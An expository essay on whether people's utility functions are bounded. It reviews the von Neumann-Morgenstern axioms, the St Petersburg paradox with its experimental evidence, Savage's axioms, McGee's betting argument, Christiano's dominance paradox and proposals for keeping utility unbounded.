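# Do ordinary people have bounded utility functions?

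## What it would mean for a person to have a bounded utility function

A person's utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that, of any two gambles, the person prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of a gamble's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A utility function is bounded if its values never rise above some fixed ceiling or fall below some fixed floor. If a person's function has a ceiling, no fortune, number of lives saved or length of life has a utility above it, and some chances of winning are so small that the person will turn down the gamble however large the prize. Ordinary people's preferences may fit a bounded function, or they may be too inconsistent to fit any utility function.

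### Building the scale from gambles

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the choices reveal an order, and the numbers 100, 0 and −8 record that order as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. In 1926 Frank Ramsey found an answer, which was to look at choices between gambles, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler form of it in 1944. Wolfgang Schwarz recounts this history in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

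The method starts with any two outcomes and assigns utility 0 to the worse one and 1 to the better one. To find the utility of a third outcome that the person ranks between them, we vary the odds of a gamble on the first two until the person is indifferent between the gamble and getting the third outcome for certain. If this happens when the gamble has a one-in-five chance of the better outcome, the third outcome has utility 1/5. For an outcome better than both, we find the chance x at which the person is indifferent between getting the outcome with utility 1 for certain and a gamble that gives the new outcome with chance x and the outcome with utility 0 otherwise. The new outcome then has utility 1/x, which is 2 if x is 1/2 and 1,000 if x is 1/1,000.

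This gives "twice as good" a definite meaning. If "nothing happens" has utility zero, one good is twice as good as another when the person is indifferent between the lesser good at some probability and the greater good at half that probability. The claim is about which risks the person would take, and it implies nothing about pleasure or moral worth. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that someone might think the value of outcomes has no upper limit and still be so averse to risk that the utility of those outcomes has an upper limit.

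The utility scale, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every preference between gambles unchanged. It makes no sense to call a 20°C day twice as hot as a 10°C day, because in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68 and 50. Likewise, "twice as good" can only mean twice as far above some agreed starting point. But a utility function with a ceiling on one scale has a ceiling on all of them, just as a limit of 100°C would also be a limit of 212°F.

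Only preferences among gambles can show whether a person's utility function is bounded. Preferences among goods the person is certain to get show only how they rank those goods, and a bounded function can represent any ranking that an unbounded one can. For example, the formula u/(1 + u) turns every utility u from zero upwards into a number below 1 and keeps the order the same.

### The axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also worked out what a person's preferences must be like for the method to succeed. There are four main conditions:

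- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two gambles, and either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out an outcome infinitely better or worse than the others.
- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Someone who would rather have a trip to Rome than a new coat would also rather have a 10% chance of Rome than a 10% chance of the coat, when the other 90% is the same either way.

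Schwarz also lists the condition that only the final probabilities matter, not the number of chance stages that produce them. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) gives a computer-checked proof that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist.

The axioms are not equally secure as requirements of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats completeness as more of a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, since a sensible person may be unable to compare two things. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, the four axioms are compatible with both bounded and unbounded utility. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) notes that Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which also cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, imply that utility is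 bounded.

### Ceilings, floors and saturation

A function is bounded above if some number is greater than all its values, and bounded below if some number is less than all of them. A bounded function is both, but a function can also be bounded on only one side. For example, the function 1 − e^(−x), where x is money gained or lost, never reaches 1 however large the gain, but falls without limit as the losses grow. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound on utility harder to believe in than an upper bound, because additional years of bad life do not seem to get less bad as they accumulate.

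Boundedness is easy to confuse with saturation and with diminishing marginal utility. Saturation is a stronger condition, under which more of a good adds nothing beyond some quantity. A bounded function need not saturate, because it can keep rising forever by smaller and smaller steps. Diminishing marginal utility is weaker than boundedness, since it requires only that each further unit add less than the one before. The square root of a quantity meets that requirement but still grows without limit. For a function to be bounded, the additions must shrink fast enough that their total never passes some limit.

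Take a function for the number of lives saved, n:

u(n) = n / (n + 1 billion)

A person with a bounded utility function might assign utility 0 to saving nobody, 0.5 to saving a billion people, about 0.91 to saving ten billion, and about 0.99 to saving a hundred billion. Saving more lives is always better, but the utility never reaches 1. This person would rather save a billion people for certain than take a 49% chance of saving any larger number, because the certain billion is worth 0.5 and the gamble is always worth less than 0.49. Saving a million people for certain has a utility of about 0.001, so they would prefer it to any chance below about 0.1% of saving any number of people.

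At small scales the same function is almost a straight line. A person who has it would give up the certain rescue of 1,000 people for any chance above 50.00005% of rescuing 2,000. Someone who valued every life equally, with no ceiling, would do so for any chance above 50%. No survey could detect the difference, and a person with this function could spend a career in public health without facing a decision in which the ceiling mattered.

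### A general test

The reasoning behind the example works for any function with a ceiling. Put "nothing" at zero and call the ceiling B. A gamble that yields a prize X with chance p, and otherwise nothing, has expected utility p × u(X). Since u(X) cannot exceed B, the gamble is worth at most p × B. A sure outcome A is worth u(A). So whenever

p < u(A) / B

the person takes A, and no improvement in the prize will change that. With a floor in place of the ceiling the test turns upside down. A person whose utilities never fall below −F, faced with a certain harm of size h, would rather run any risk with a chance below h/F, however terrible the thing risked.

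Without a ceiling, for any sure outcome A and any chance p above zero, some prize has a utility greater than u(A)/p, and the person gives up A for that chance of it. Beckstead and Thomas call this disposition recklessness and prove that someone who maximizes expected utility has it if and only if their utility function has no upper bound. Robert Aumann used the same implication to argue for bounds. If utilities were unbounded, then for any chance, however slim, some prize would be good enough that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of it, and accept a far worse outcome if the gamble failed. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports the argument and describes it as very convincing. Whether it convinces others will depend on how sure they are that no prize could be good enough to justify such a gamble.

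A person might also refuse such gambles because they ignore small probabilities, treating any chance below some threshold as zero. In principle the two explanations make different predictions. With a bounded function, the cutoff below which no prize is big enough rises with the value of the sure thing. In the example, it is 50% when the sure thing is a billion lives, about 0.1% when it is a million and about 0.0001% when it is a thousand. Someone who ignores chances below one in a thousand has the same cutoff whatever the sure thing is. Ordinary caution about risk does not explain such refusals by itself. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious person gives the better outcomes less weight than their probabilities, but Beckstead and Thomas show that such a person will still accept a gamble at any odds if the prize is big enough, unless their utility is bounded.

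### What finitely many choices can show

The test covers every possible prize, and nobody can offer them all. If a person turns down a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion people, they might have accepted the same odds of saving more. If they accept, their utility may still be bounded, but with a higher bound than the experimenter guessed, so that they would refuse only at longer odds.

Even in principle, a finite number of choices between gambles with finitely many outcomes can't show whether someone's utility function is bounded. Suppose researchers record a thousand such choices, in which the largest outcome involves ten billion lives, and find a utility function that fits them all. Any function that matches it up to ten billion fits the choices equally well, whatever shape it takes afterwards. For instance, the function n/(n + 1 billion) always stays below 1, and at ten billion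 lives it is rising by about 0.008 per billion. Replacing the curve beyond that point with a straight line of the same slope gives a function with no ceiling, which passes 1 at 21 billion lives. A question about 21 billion lives could distinguish the two functions, but then a new straight line could start at 30 billion. Researchers could likewise take an unbounded function that fits the choices and bend it towards a ceiling just past the last data point.

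Some other assumptions in choice theory also cannot be tested with finite data. Dale (2022), in *The Model Theory of Falsification*, counts a theory as falsifiable if some finite set of observations could refute it. Transitivity is falsifiable, because one person preferring A to B, B to C and C to A would refute it. One of the technical axioms behind numerical utility is not, because any finite record of choices that is consistent with the other axioms is also consistent with that one. Economists have long known that a finite record of purchases cannot show whether marginal utility diminishes. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, identify settings in which assuming that preferences are convex (roughly, that people like mixtures at least as well as extremes) adds nothing testable beyond rationality. None of these results concerns a ceiling on utility, but testing for a ceiling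 with finite data runs into much the same problem.

More data helps only in a limited sense. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers a subject, Bob, a series of pairs of options. They prove that Alice's estimate will settle on Bob's true preferences as the number of choices grows without limit, provided his preferences meet certain conditions. One condition rules out broad regions of indifference, because if Bob were indifferent between everything, he could make any series of choices. But after any finite number of choices, Alice still has not seen what Bob would do with prizes beyond those she has offered.

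A finite record of choices can show how someone's preferences behave over the range tested, and whether any single utility function fits them there. The second can be tested exactly. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) lists the main tests, including a condition that a finite set of purchases satisfies if and only if some utility function could have produced it, and a test by Kubler, Selden and Wei for expected utility with known probabilities.

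People can also state a rule that covers infinitely many cases, such as "I would never give up a million certain lives for a one-in-a-million chance of anything" or "twice as many lives are always twice as good". The second rule describes an unbounded function in one short sentence, so the finite size of the brain does not settle whether a person's utility function is bounded. A stated rule is some evidence of what a person endorses, but they might not follow it when actually offered the prize.

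A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong forum post defending bounded utility, raised a practical objection to the whole inquiry. The commenter argued that a ceiling low enough to affect real decisions looks like scope insensitivity, the habit of valuing a large quantity little more than a small one, while a ceiling far above anything people could ever bring about makes no practical difference. The post's author accepted that the ceiling they had in mind was too high to affect practical decisions, but defended it as a way to clarify one's values. That seems a fair answer, though it makes the claim more about people's ideals than their behaviour.

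### Three things "have" can mean

The claim that people have bounded utility functions may be a prediction that their choices will match those a bounded function gives for the same options. It may instead be about the preferences people would have after noticing and considering the conflicts among their present ones. Or it may be that people ought to have such a function because consistency requires it, whatever they want now or would come to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly distinguishes describing behaviour from setting a standard for it, using the example of Peano's axioms, which define correct addition but don't describe how people add.

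*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues largely from introspection. Its author tries to imagine ever better worlds and finds that each improvement adds less, as if they were approaching an optimum, whereas someone who cared only about the number of paper clips could always add more without diminishing returns. This is some evidence about one person's reflective preferences, but very little about how that person would choose between real gambles. The author also allows that other people's values may have a different shape.

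On the predictive claim, many researchers think the evidence already shows that people have no utility function, bounded or unbounded. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) sets out the case. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. In experiments, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people reliably violate independence, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preference reversals that seem to violate transitivity.

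The evidence that people violate transitivity is the weaker part of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites later work arguing that many of the supposed violations compare a person's preferences at different times, and changing one's mind doesn't violate transitivity. The violations of independence are harder to explain away. One can always save the theory by building every impulse and bias into the utilities, for example by saying that the grocery shopper loves a bargain. Meacham and Weisberg object that utility then becomes whatever part of a choice belief doesn't explain, which makes the claim that people maximize it trivial.

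Schwarz, in the textbook's chapter *Bounded Rationality*, grants that real people do not maximize expected utility. Someone offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds will almost certainly fail, even though they would like the money and could easily say "181 and 457". Schwarz replies that models are meant to pick out interesting and robust patterns, and a model can still do that if it gets details wrong. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* also accepts that some enormously complicated function could model a person, but asks whether it would be the most useful model available. Meacham and Weisberg think not, because rivals such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory are no more complicated in kind and predict choices better.

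Even if Schwarz is right that approximations are useful, a function could predict decisions about insurance and groceries quite well without showing whether a person's utility has a ceiling, since that depends on outcomes far outside the range where anyone has checked the fit. The claim about reflective preferences also has a gap. Meacham and Weisberg warn that a person could arrive at consistent preferences in many ways, and that psychology has no evidence about which of them real people would take. Two people who start with the same conflicting preferences might resolve them differently, and only one of them might end up with a ceiling.

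## The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, the house flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player's prize doubles with every flip. Heads on the first flip wins $2, heads on the second wins $4, heads on the third wins $8, and so on without end. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so every possible prize adds exactly $1 to the average payoff:

1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

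The game's average payoff is infinite, so someone who valued gambles at their average payoff would give everything they own for a single play, even though three plays in four end with a prize of $4 or less. Real people won't do that. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few of us would pay even $25. One explanation is that very large sums are worth less to people than their size suggests. Many economists went further and concluded that utility has an upper limit.

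The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713, using a die. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer, also a Swiss mathematician, replaced the die with a coin and made the prizes 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on. The name comes from the St Petersburg journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a solution in 1738, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts. Some writers start the prizes at 1 and others at 2, but the average payoff is infinite either way.

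### From Cramer to Menger

Cramer's letter gave two answers. The first was that utility saturates, or stops rising, once a prize is large enough. Sensible people, he wrote, value money by the use they can make of it, and a prize above 10 or 20 million coins would please him no more than 10 or 20 million. Suppose utility rises in step with money up to 2^24 coins, about 17 million, and then stops. Cramer's game is then worth 13 coins, because the first 24 prizes add half a coin each and all the larger ones together add one more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry, *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998), makes the same calculation for the game that starts at $2 and gets a little over $25, which is close to Hacking's guess. It also points out that most people who think about the matter doubt that an extra dollar ever becomes literally worthless.

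Cramer expected that doubt and offered an alternative with no ceiling, in which the value of money is the square root of its amount. The expected utility of the game is then

1/2 × √1 + 1/4 × √2 + 1/8 × √4 + … ≈ 1.71,

which is the utility of about 2.9 coins. According to Wang, Sun and Smith (2016), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Cramer was not happy with the square root, and Nicolaus Bernoulli thought the whole approach missed the real reason. Nicolaus believed that people treat a very small chance of winning as no chance at all. If chances of 1/32 and below count for nothing, the game is worth 2 coins. But he admitted that he could find no principled place to put the cutoff.

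Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to use the logarithm, which has no upper bound, like the square root. Each doubling of a person's wealth then adds the same amount of utility. If we apply the logarithm to the prizes alone, the game that starts at $2 is worth $4. If we apply it to everything the player owns, as Bernoulli did, the game's worth depends on how rich the player is.

In 1934 the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that these curves only work against the prizes Nicolaus and Cramer happened to choose. Take any utility function without a ceiling, and let the prize for heads on flip n be large enough to have a utility of 2^n. Such a prize always exists, because the function has no ceiling. Against the logarithm (to base 10), prizes of 10 to the power 2^n do the job:

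| First heads on flip | Chance | Prize | Utility of the prize | Chance × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $10,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $100 million | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $10^16 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $10^32 | 32 | 1 |

Every entry in the last column is again 1, so the expected utility is infinite. A person with logarithmic utility would pay any amount they had for one play, despite an even chance of getting back only $100. This method doesn't work if the utility function has an upper bound B. Once 2^n exceeds B, no prize has the required utility, and no version of the game can have an expected utility above B.

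Menger concluded that only an upper limit on utility could resolve the paradox, but he also suggested that people give small chances too little weight and ignore the smallest, which would resolve it too. His argument depends on how confident we are that a person would not pay just any price for the richer game. Money is a poor test of that, because by the fourth flip the prize is far more than all the wealth in the world. Robert Aumann suggested other kinds of prizes, such as religious or aesthetic experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests days in heaven, and asks why the thousandth day there should be worth less than the first. Someone could therefore accept that the utility of money is bounded without accepting that the utility of all goods is.

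People may also bid low only because they doubt the house could pay. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar, since they are pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. If the house can pay at most 2^25 dollars, about $33.6 million, the game that starts at $2 has an average payoff of only $26. An experimenter can rule out this explanation for low bids by limiting the number of flips.

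### What people bid

Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, ran the game for real money with 20 students at Duke University. A week beforehand, they gave each student $5 or $10, so that the money would feel like the student's own. Each student then named the most they would pay for a game with prizes starting at $1. The experimenters drew a price at random, and students who had bid more than that paid the price and played. The median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people answered the same question hypothetically, and their median bid was $1.50. About 31% of these people offered exactly $1, about a quarter offered more than $2, and the highest offer was $50,000.

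These bids are too low for a ceiling on utility to explain. If utility rose in proportion to money up to a ceiling, as in Cramer's first answer, the ceiling would have to be at $3 for the game to be worth $1.75, and the student would be no happier to win $1 million than $3. Hayden and Platt also varied the smallest prize, from one cent to $4. With a ceiling at $3, the one-cent game would be worth about 5 cents, five times its smallest prize, and the $4 game would be worth $3, less than its smallest prize. But the actual bids stayed near one and a half times the smallest prize in every version.

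The most relevant test limits the number of flips. Hayden and Platt asked survey respondents to bid on games that stopped after 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 flips. The top prize rose from $8 to $32,768 and the average payoff from $2.50 to $8.50, but the median bids were all $1.50 or $2, with no significant difference between any two versions. A ceiling on utility can affect a bid only if some prizes are large enough to come near it, and $8 is far too small. Since people bid as little for the game with an $8 top prize as for the endless game, their low bids for the endless game are poor evidence that they have a ceiling.

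The result doesn't rule out a utility function that flattens early but keeps rising without limit. If utility is the logarithm of the prize alone, which has no upper bound, the game with a top prize of $8 is worth $1.83 and the endless game is worth $2, so bids should be low and barely change as the top prize rises. But this calculation ignores the player's other wealth. Bernoulli's own version includes it, and for someone with $1,000 it predicts bids of about $2.50 for the $8 game and about $6 for the endless one, a difference the survey should have detected.

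Hayden and Platt propose that people bid the median payoff, which lies between $1 and $2 in all these games. Of 254 comments in which respondents explained their bids, 41% were about the chance of winning particular amounts, and only 3% mentioned anything like a utility curve. Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, had found that both experts and novices bid as if they calculated the expected number of flips, which is two, and offered the prize for that number. Hayden and Platt also found that people offered more per game for 10, 100 or 1,000 plays than for one, and they argue that diminishing marginal utility predicts the opposite. This argument seems wrong, because averaging over many plays reduces the risk, and someone who valued prizes by their square root would also pay more per game for ten plays than for one.

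Other experiments with limited games show a similar pattern. In *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) offered 30 people at the University of Magdeburg nine games, which stopped after one to nine flips and paid nothing if no heads had appeared. The prizes started at €2, so each extra flip added €1 to the average payoff, and each game cost 25 cents less than its average payoff. The subjects played with their own money, and one of each person's nine decisions counted. For the one-flip game, at €0.75, 87% accepted. Acceptance fell to 53% at five flips and 17% at nine, where the price was €8.75 and the top prize €512. Most people, then, would not pay an extra euro for a small chance of a prize in the hundreds of euros. They would still have had a use for more than €512, so they must have refused for some other reason.

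In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Neugebauer (2010) found that bids stopped changing once the top prize passed €16 and its chance fell below 1/16. He takes this as support for Nicolaus Bernoulli and concludes that people neglect prizes with chances of about 1/64 or less. This can't be right as a general rule, since many people buy lottery tickets at far longer odds. The French naturalist Buffon put the cutoff at 1/10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the day and gives it no thought. If people do have a cutoff, it seems to depend heavily on what they are deciding.

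An experiment with losses is evidence against both explanations. In *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, Cox, Kroll and colleagues offered 15 students n euros to play a game of at most n coin flips, in which they would lose €2 if heads first came up on the first flip, €4 if on the second, €8 if on the third, and so on. The students turned down longer games more often. Rejections rose from 40% at one flip to 67% at three, and kept rising. Someone who ignored small chances should have found the longer games more attractive, because the payment grows while the worst losses become too unlikely to count. So should someone whose utility had a floor not far below zero.

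The same researchers then replaced money with minutes of waiting in a bare cabin without a phone or a book. In a separate test, 27 of 36 students chose the riskier of two waiting times often enough to count as risk-seeking. Yet two other groups of 25 refused the longer St Petersburg games, just as people do with money. Cox and colleagues conclude that neither diminishing utility nor the neglect of small chances can explain the paradox, because the same people should not be both fond of risk and afraid of it. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The separate test involved waits of at most an hour, while the longest game could keep someone in the cabin for more than eight hours. Also, 19 of the 27 risk-seekers only just qualified, by taking the riskier option when its average wait was two minutes longer.

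*A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of the St. Petersburg Paradox* (Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which a person imagines just one outcome of the game and bases their bid on it, rather than adding up all the outcomes. The model gives extreme outcomes extra weight in determining which one is imagined, because people tend to overestimate how likely those are. Most simulated bids are still low, because small prizes are so much more common. With one imagined outcome per person, the model reproduces the low bids, the weak effect of limiting the flips, the higher bids for repeated games and the way bids follow the smallest prize. It assumes that the utility of a gain x is x^0.35, which is unbounded. The main findings about this game are therefore consistent with people having unbounded utility functions, provided that they think about one outcome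 and not all of them.

In cumulative prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 version of prospect theory, people overweight small chances. Marc Rieger and Mei Wang showed in 2006 that this can also bring the paradox back, even for the original prizes. Kahneman and Tversky estimated that the value of a gain x grows like x^0.88, while the weight of a small chance p shrinks only like p^0.61. Each further flip doubles the prize and halves its chance, which multiplies the prize's contribution to the total by about 2^0.88 / 2^0.61, or 1.2, so the total is infinite. The original 1979 version avoids this because it assumes that people discard extremely unlikely outcomes before evaluating the gamble, as Neugebauer points out.

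### Savage's axioms and a common slip

Even if people's bids don't show that their utility is bounded, consistency might require it to be. The best-known argument for this comes from Savage's axioms. In Savage's theory, an act is any assignment of outcomes to the possible states of the world, and a person ranks all acts, including those with infinitely many possible outcomes. The argument relies mainly on two of the axioms. The sure-thing principle is that the preference between two acts depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. The other, a dominance axiom, is that someone who prefers act F to every outcome that act G could produce does not prefer G to F.

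Savage did not at first realize that these axioms rule out unbounded utility. Peter Fishburn proved it later, and Savage included the result in the book's second edition. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Suppose utility has no ceiling. For every n there is then a prize with utility of at least 2^n, and since any assignment of outcomes to states is an act, some act pays the nth prize with chance 1/2^n. Call this act the game.
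2. The game is better than any single outcome. Take an outcome with utility 1,000. If we stop the game after 1,001 flips and give an outcome with utility 0 when no heads has appeared, the expected utility is at least 1,001, which is already better. The full game is at least as good as the shortened one, because it never gives a worse result.
3. Now improve the prize for heads on the first flip and leave the rest alone. By the sure-thing principle, the improved game is better than the original.
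4. But every prize in the improved game is a single outcome, and by step 2 the original game is better than each of them. By the dominance axiom, the improved game is not better than the original. This contradicts step 3.

With a ceiling the argument stops at step 1, because the prizes it needs don't exist.

Some writers attribute the same consequence to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does so because continuity rules out any outcome with infinite utility. But utility can be finite for every outcome and still have no ceiling, just as every whole number is finite and there is no largest one. A person whose utility is simply the number of dollars they have satisfies all four axioms for gambles with finitely many outcomes. For example, continuity requires that some gamble between $1 and $1 million be exactly as good as $2 for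 certain. For this person, that gamble gives a 1 in 999,999 chance of $1 million and $1 otherwise.

We can derive a ceiling on utility only if we allow gambles with infinitely many outcomes and add a further condition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms alone would let someone assign a utility of 1,000 to the full game and 2,000 to the version that stops after 2,000 flips, which is odd because the full game never pays less. A dominance condition like Savage's rules this out, but it is not one of the four axioms. So an ordinary person can have consistent preferences about every gamble they will ever meet without being committed to a ceiling.

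### Good bets that lose together

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that anyone with unbounded utility will accept a series of bets that together are certain to lose. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines the argument, which works with any endless list of possibilities. With a coin that someone flips until it lands heads, and stakes measured in units of utility, the bets could go like this:

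| First heads on flip | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | All bets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | +6 | −7 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | +22 | −23 | −1 |

Bet 3 wins 62 if the first heads comes on the fourth flip. In that case Bet 4 loses 63, and the later bets follow the same pattern. Each bet has an expected utility of exactly 1, which is 1/4 × 6 − 1/2 × 1 for Bet 1 and 1/8 × 22 − 1/4 × 7 for Bet 2, so someone who maximizes expected utility accepts every one of them. But whenever the first heads comes, the player ends up down by 1, because any win comes with a loss one unit larger on the next bet.

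The stakes must more than double with each bet, so nobody can offer the whole series to someone whose utility is bounded. Nobody can take infinitely many bets, and with any finite number the problem disappears. A player who takes only the first three has a 7/8 chance of losing 1 but a 1/16 chance of winning 62, so the three bets together have an expected value of 3. McGee concedes that people never face an infinite series of bets, but replies that it would be surprising if we could be rational only because we face finitely many choices.

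A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares the argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − …. Grouping the terms as (−1 + 2) + (−3 + 4) + … gives 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Grouping them as −1 + (2 − 3) + (4 − 5) + … gives −1 − 1 − 1 − …, which is minus infinity. Mathematicians conclude that some sums have no value, not that there must be a largest whole number. Similarly, McGee's bets seem to refute only the habit of judging an infinite package by adding up the values of its parts. A person could give up that habit without changing how much they value anything, but they would still need some other way to judge the package.

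### A gamble that is better than itself

Paul Christiano has made an argument that doesn't mention utility functions or assume that preferences are complete or transitive. It starts from "nothing" and an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, so that a person would swap any prize for a coin flip between nothing and the next prize. Someone with nothing would also take a coin flip between nothing and the first prize, since they can't lose by it.

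Suppose this person has a ticket that yields nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. Whatever the ticket yields, they would want to make the swap. Christiano's dominance condition is that replacing every possible result of a gamble with something better makes the gamble better. So the person prefers the ticket with swaps to the plain ticket.

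But the two tickets have the same odds. With the swaps, the person has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of the first prize, which they get if the plain ticket would have yielded nothing and the coin flip then goes well. They have a 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance of the second prize, which they get if the plain ticket would have yielded the first and the flip goes well. The later prizes work the same way, and in the remaining half of cases they get nothing. Since the odds are the same, preferring the ticket with the swaps amounts to preferring the ticket to itself. Beckstead and Thomas give a very similar argument that uses transitivity instead.

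If penalties are also unlimited, a weaker condition is enough to cause trouble. Suppose a gamble's possible results have utilities of +3, −9, +27, −81 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Their contributions to expected utility are +1.5, −2.25, +3.38, −5.06 and so on, growing in size. If the results are paired off from the start, each pair's total is negative, so the gamble is a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing. If the first result is set aside and the rest are paired off, every part is positive, so the gamble is also a mixture of gambles that are all better than nothing. Anyone who thinks that a mixture of good gambles is good and a mixture of bad gambles is bad has to call this gamble both good and bad. The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described in 2004, has a related defect. Its expected utility is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on,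 which comes to about 0.69 in that order, about 0.35 in another, and any other number if the terms are reordered suitably.

Christiano thinks that the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utility, but notes that people can't simply choose to do so. Whether someone finds each prize on the list more than twice as good as the last is a fact about their preferences, and proving that such preferences lead to trouble doesn't change that fact. For people with these preferences, Christiano at first recommended the drastic step of no longer describing uncertainty with probabilities. Later, Christiano became more sympathetic to giving up dominance for infinite mixtures, while still finding it jarring.

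To several of Christiano's critics, giving up dominance there seems the smaller sacrifice. They point out that the proof assumes a person has preferences about every infinite mixture of gambles, and that we only choose between options we can describe and compare in finitely many steps. If each gamble has only finitely many possible outcomes, no contradiction arises. Christiano replies that it is then hard to say in what sense the other outcomes exist. If someone may face any of infinitely many decisions, each with a few possible outcomes, then their parents were already choosing between infinite mixtures when they decided how to raise them.

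### Keeping utility unbounded

Richard Kennaway argues that the problem arises because Savage's theory admits every infinite gamble at the outset. Kennaway's revised axioms begin with acts that have finitely many outcomes and add infinite ones only as limits of these. This approach follows the theory of integration, in which mathematicians define the area under simple curves, extend the definition by taking limits, and accept that some functions have no integral. All preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms also satisfy the revised ones, but the revised ones allow unbounded utility too. They give a finite value to a game whose prizes rise by a fixed amount of utility with each flip. Savage's axioms rule out such a series of prizes because it would eventually exceed the bound on utility. The revised axioms give the St Petersburg game an infinite value, and they give no value to games with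 alternating gains and losses like the one above.

Kennaway's system fails to capture some clear preferences. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays $1 more than the St Petersburg game however the coin falls, and almost anyone would rather play it. In Kennaway's system both are infinitely valuable and neither is better, so the sure-thing principle fails for such games. Colyvan proposes comparing two gambles flip by flip and averaging the differences, which makes the Petrograd game better by exactly 1. But this method can't compare some other games. Martin Peterson imagines a game that awards a free play of the St Petersburg game if heads first comes up on the second flip, and another that awards it if heads first comes up on the third. The first is clearly better, but the differences are infinite in both directions and have no average. Number systems in which some infinities are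 larger than others don't protect unbounded utility from Christiano's argument either, because that argument is about preferences and doesn't use numbers.

A more modest proposal is to leave utility unbounded and consider only gambles whose average utility is finite. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, showed that this can be done rigorously. He extended both Savage's theory and von Neumann and Morgenstern's with a condition called truncation-continuity, which relates the value of a gamble to the values of its cut-off versions. The extended theories cover any gamble with finite average utility, including those with no largest outcome, such as a normal distribution. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* gets a similar result by dropping the assumption that a person can rank every pair of acts. In the theory of Richard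 Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the available gambles are part of the world the person lives in, and nobody can construct others at will. Utility can then be unbounded as long as the available gambles don't include the paradoxical games.

Whether this is enough depends on what the person believes. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives the example of someone who values each planet in the universe at 1 and thinks there is a 1/2 chance of exactly one planet, a 1/4 chance of two, a 1/8 chance of three, and so on. This person's utility has no ceiling, but their expected utility is 2. They are also safe from McGee's bets, because they think it almost impossible that a casino could hand out as many planets as the bets require.

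The post's author objects that such beliefs penalize large numbers in a very strange way. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson have observed that even a small probability of the game itself causes trouble. If someone gives even a one-in-a-trillion chance that a stranger's offer of the St Petersburg game is genuine, and the prizes are in units of utility, accepting the offer has infinite expected utility. Peter de Blanc studied a more general version of the problem. Suppose a person gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can describe, and more to those with shorter programs. If their utility function is computable and has no ceiling, a short program can pick a target utility at random with the odds of the St Petersburg game, then search through the possible outcomes until it finds one with at least that much utility. The person's beliefs therefore already contain a St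 Petersburg game, even if no one has offered them one.

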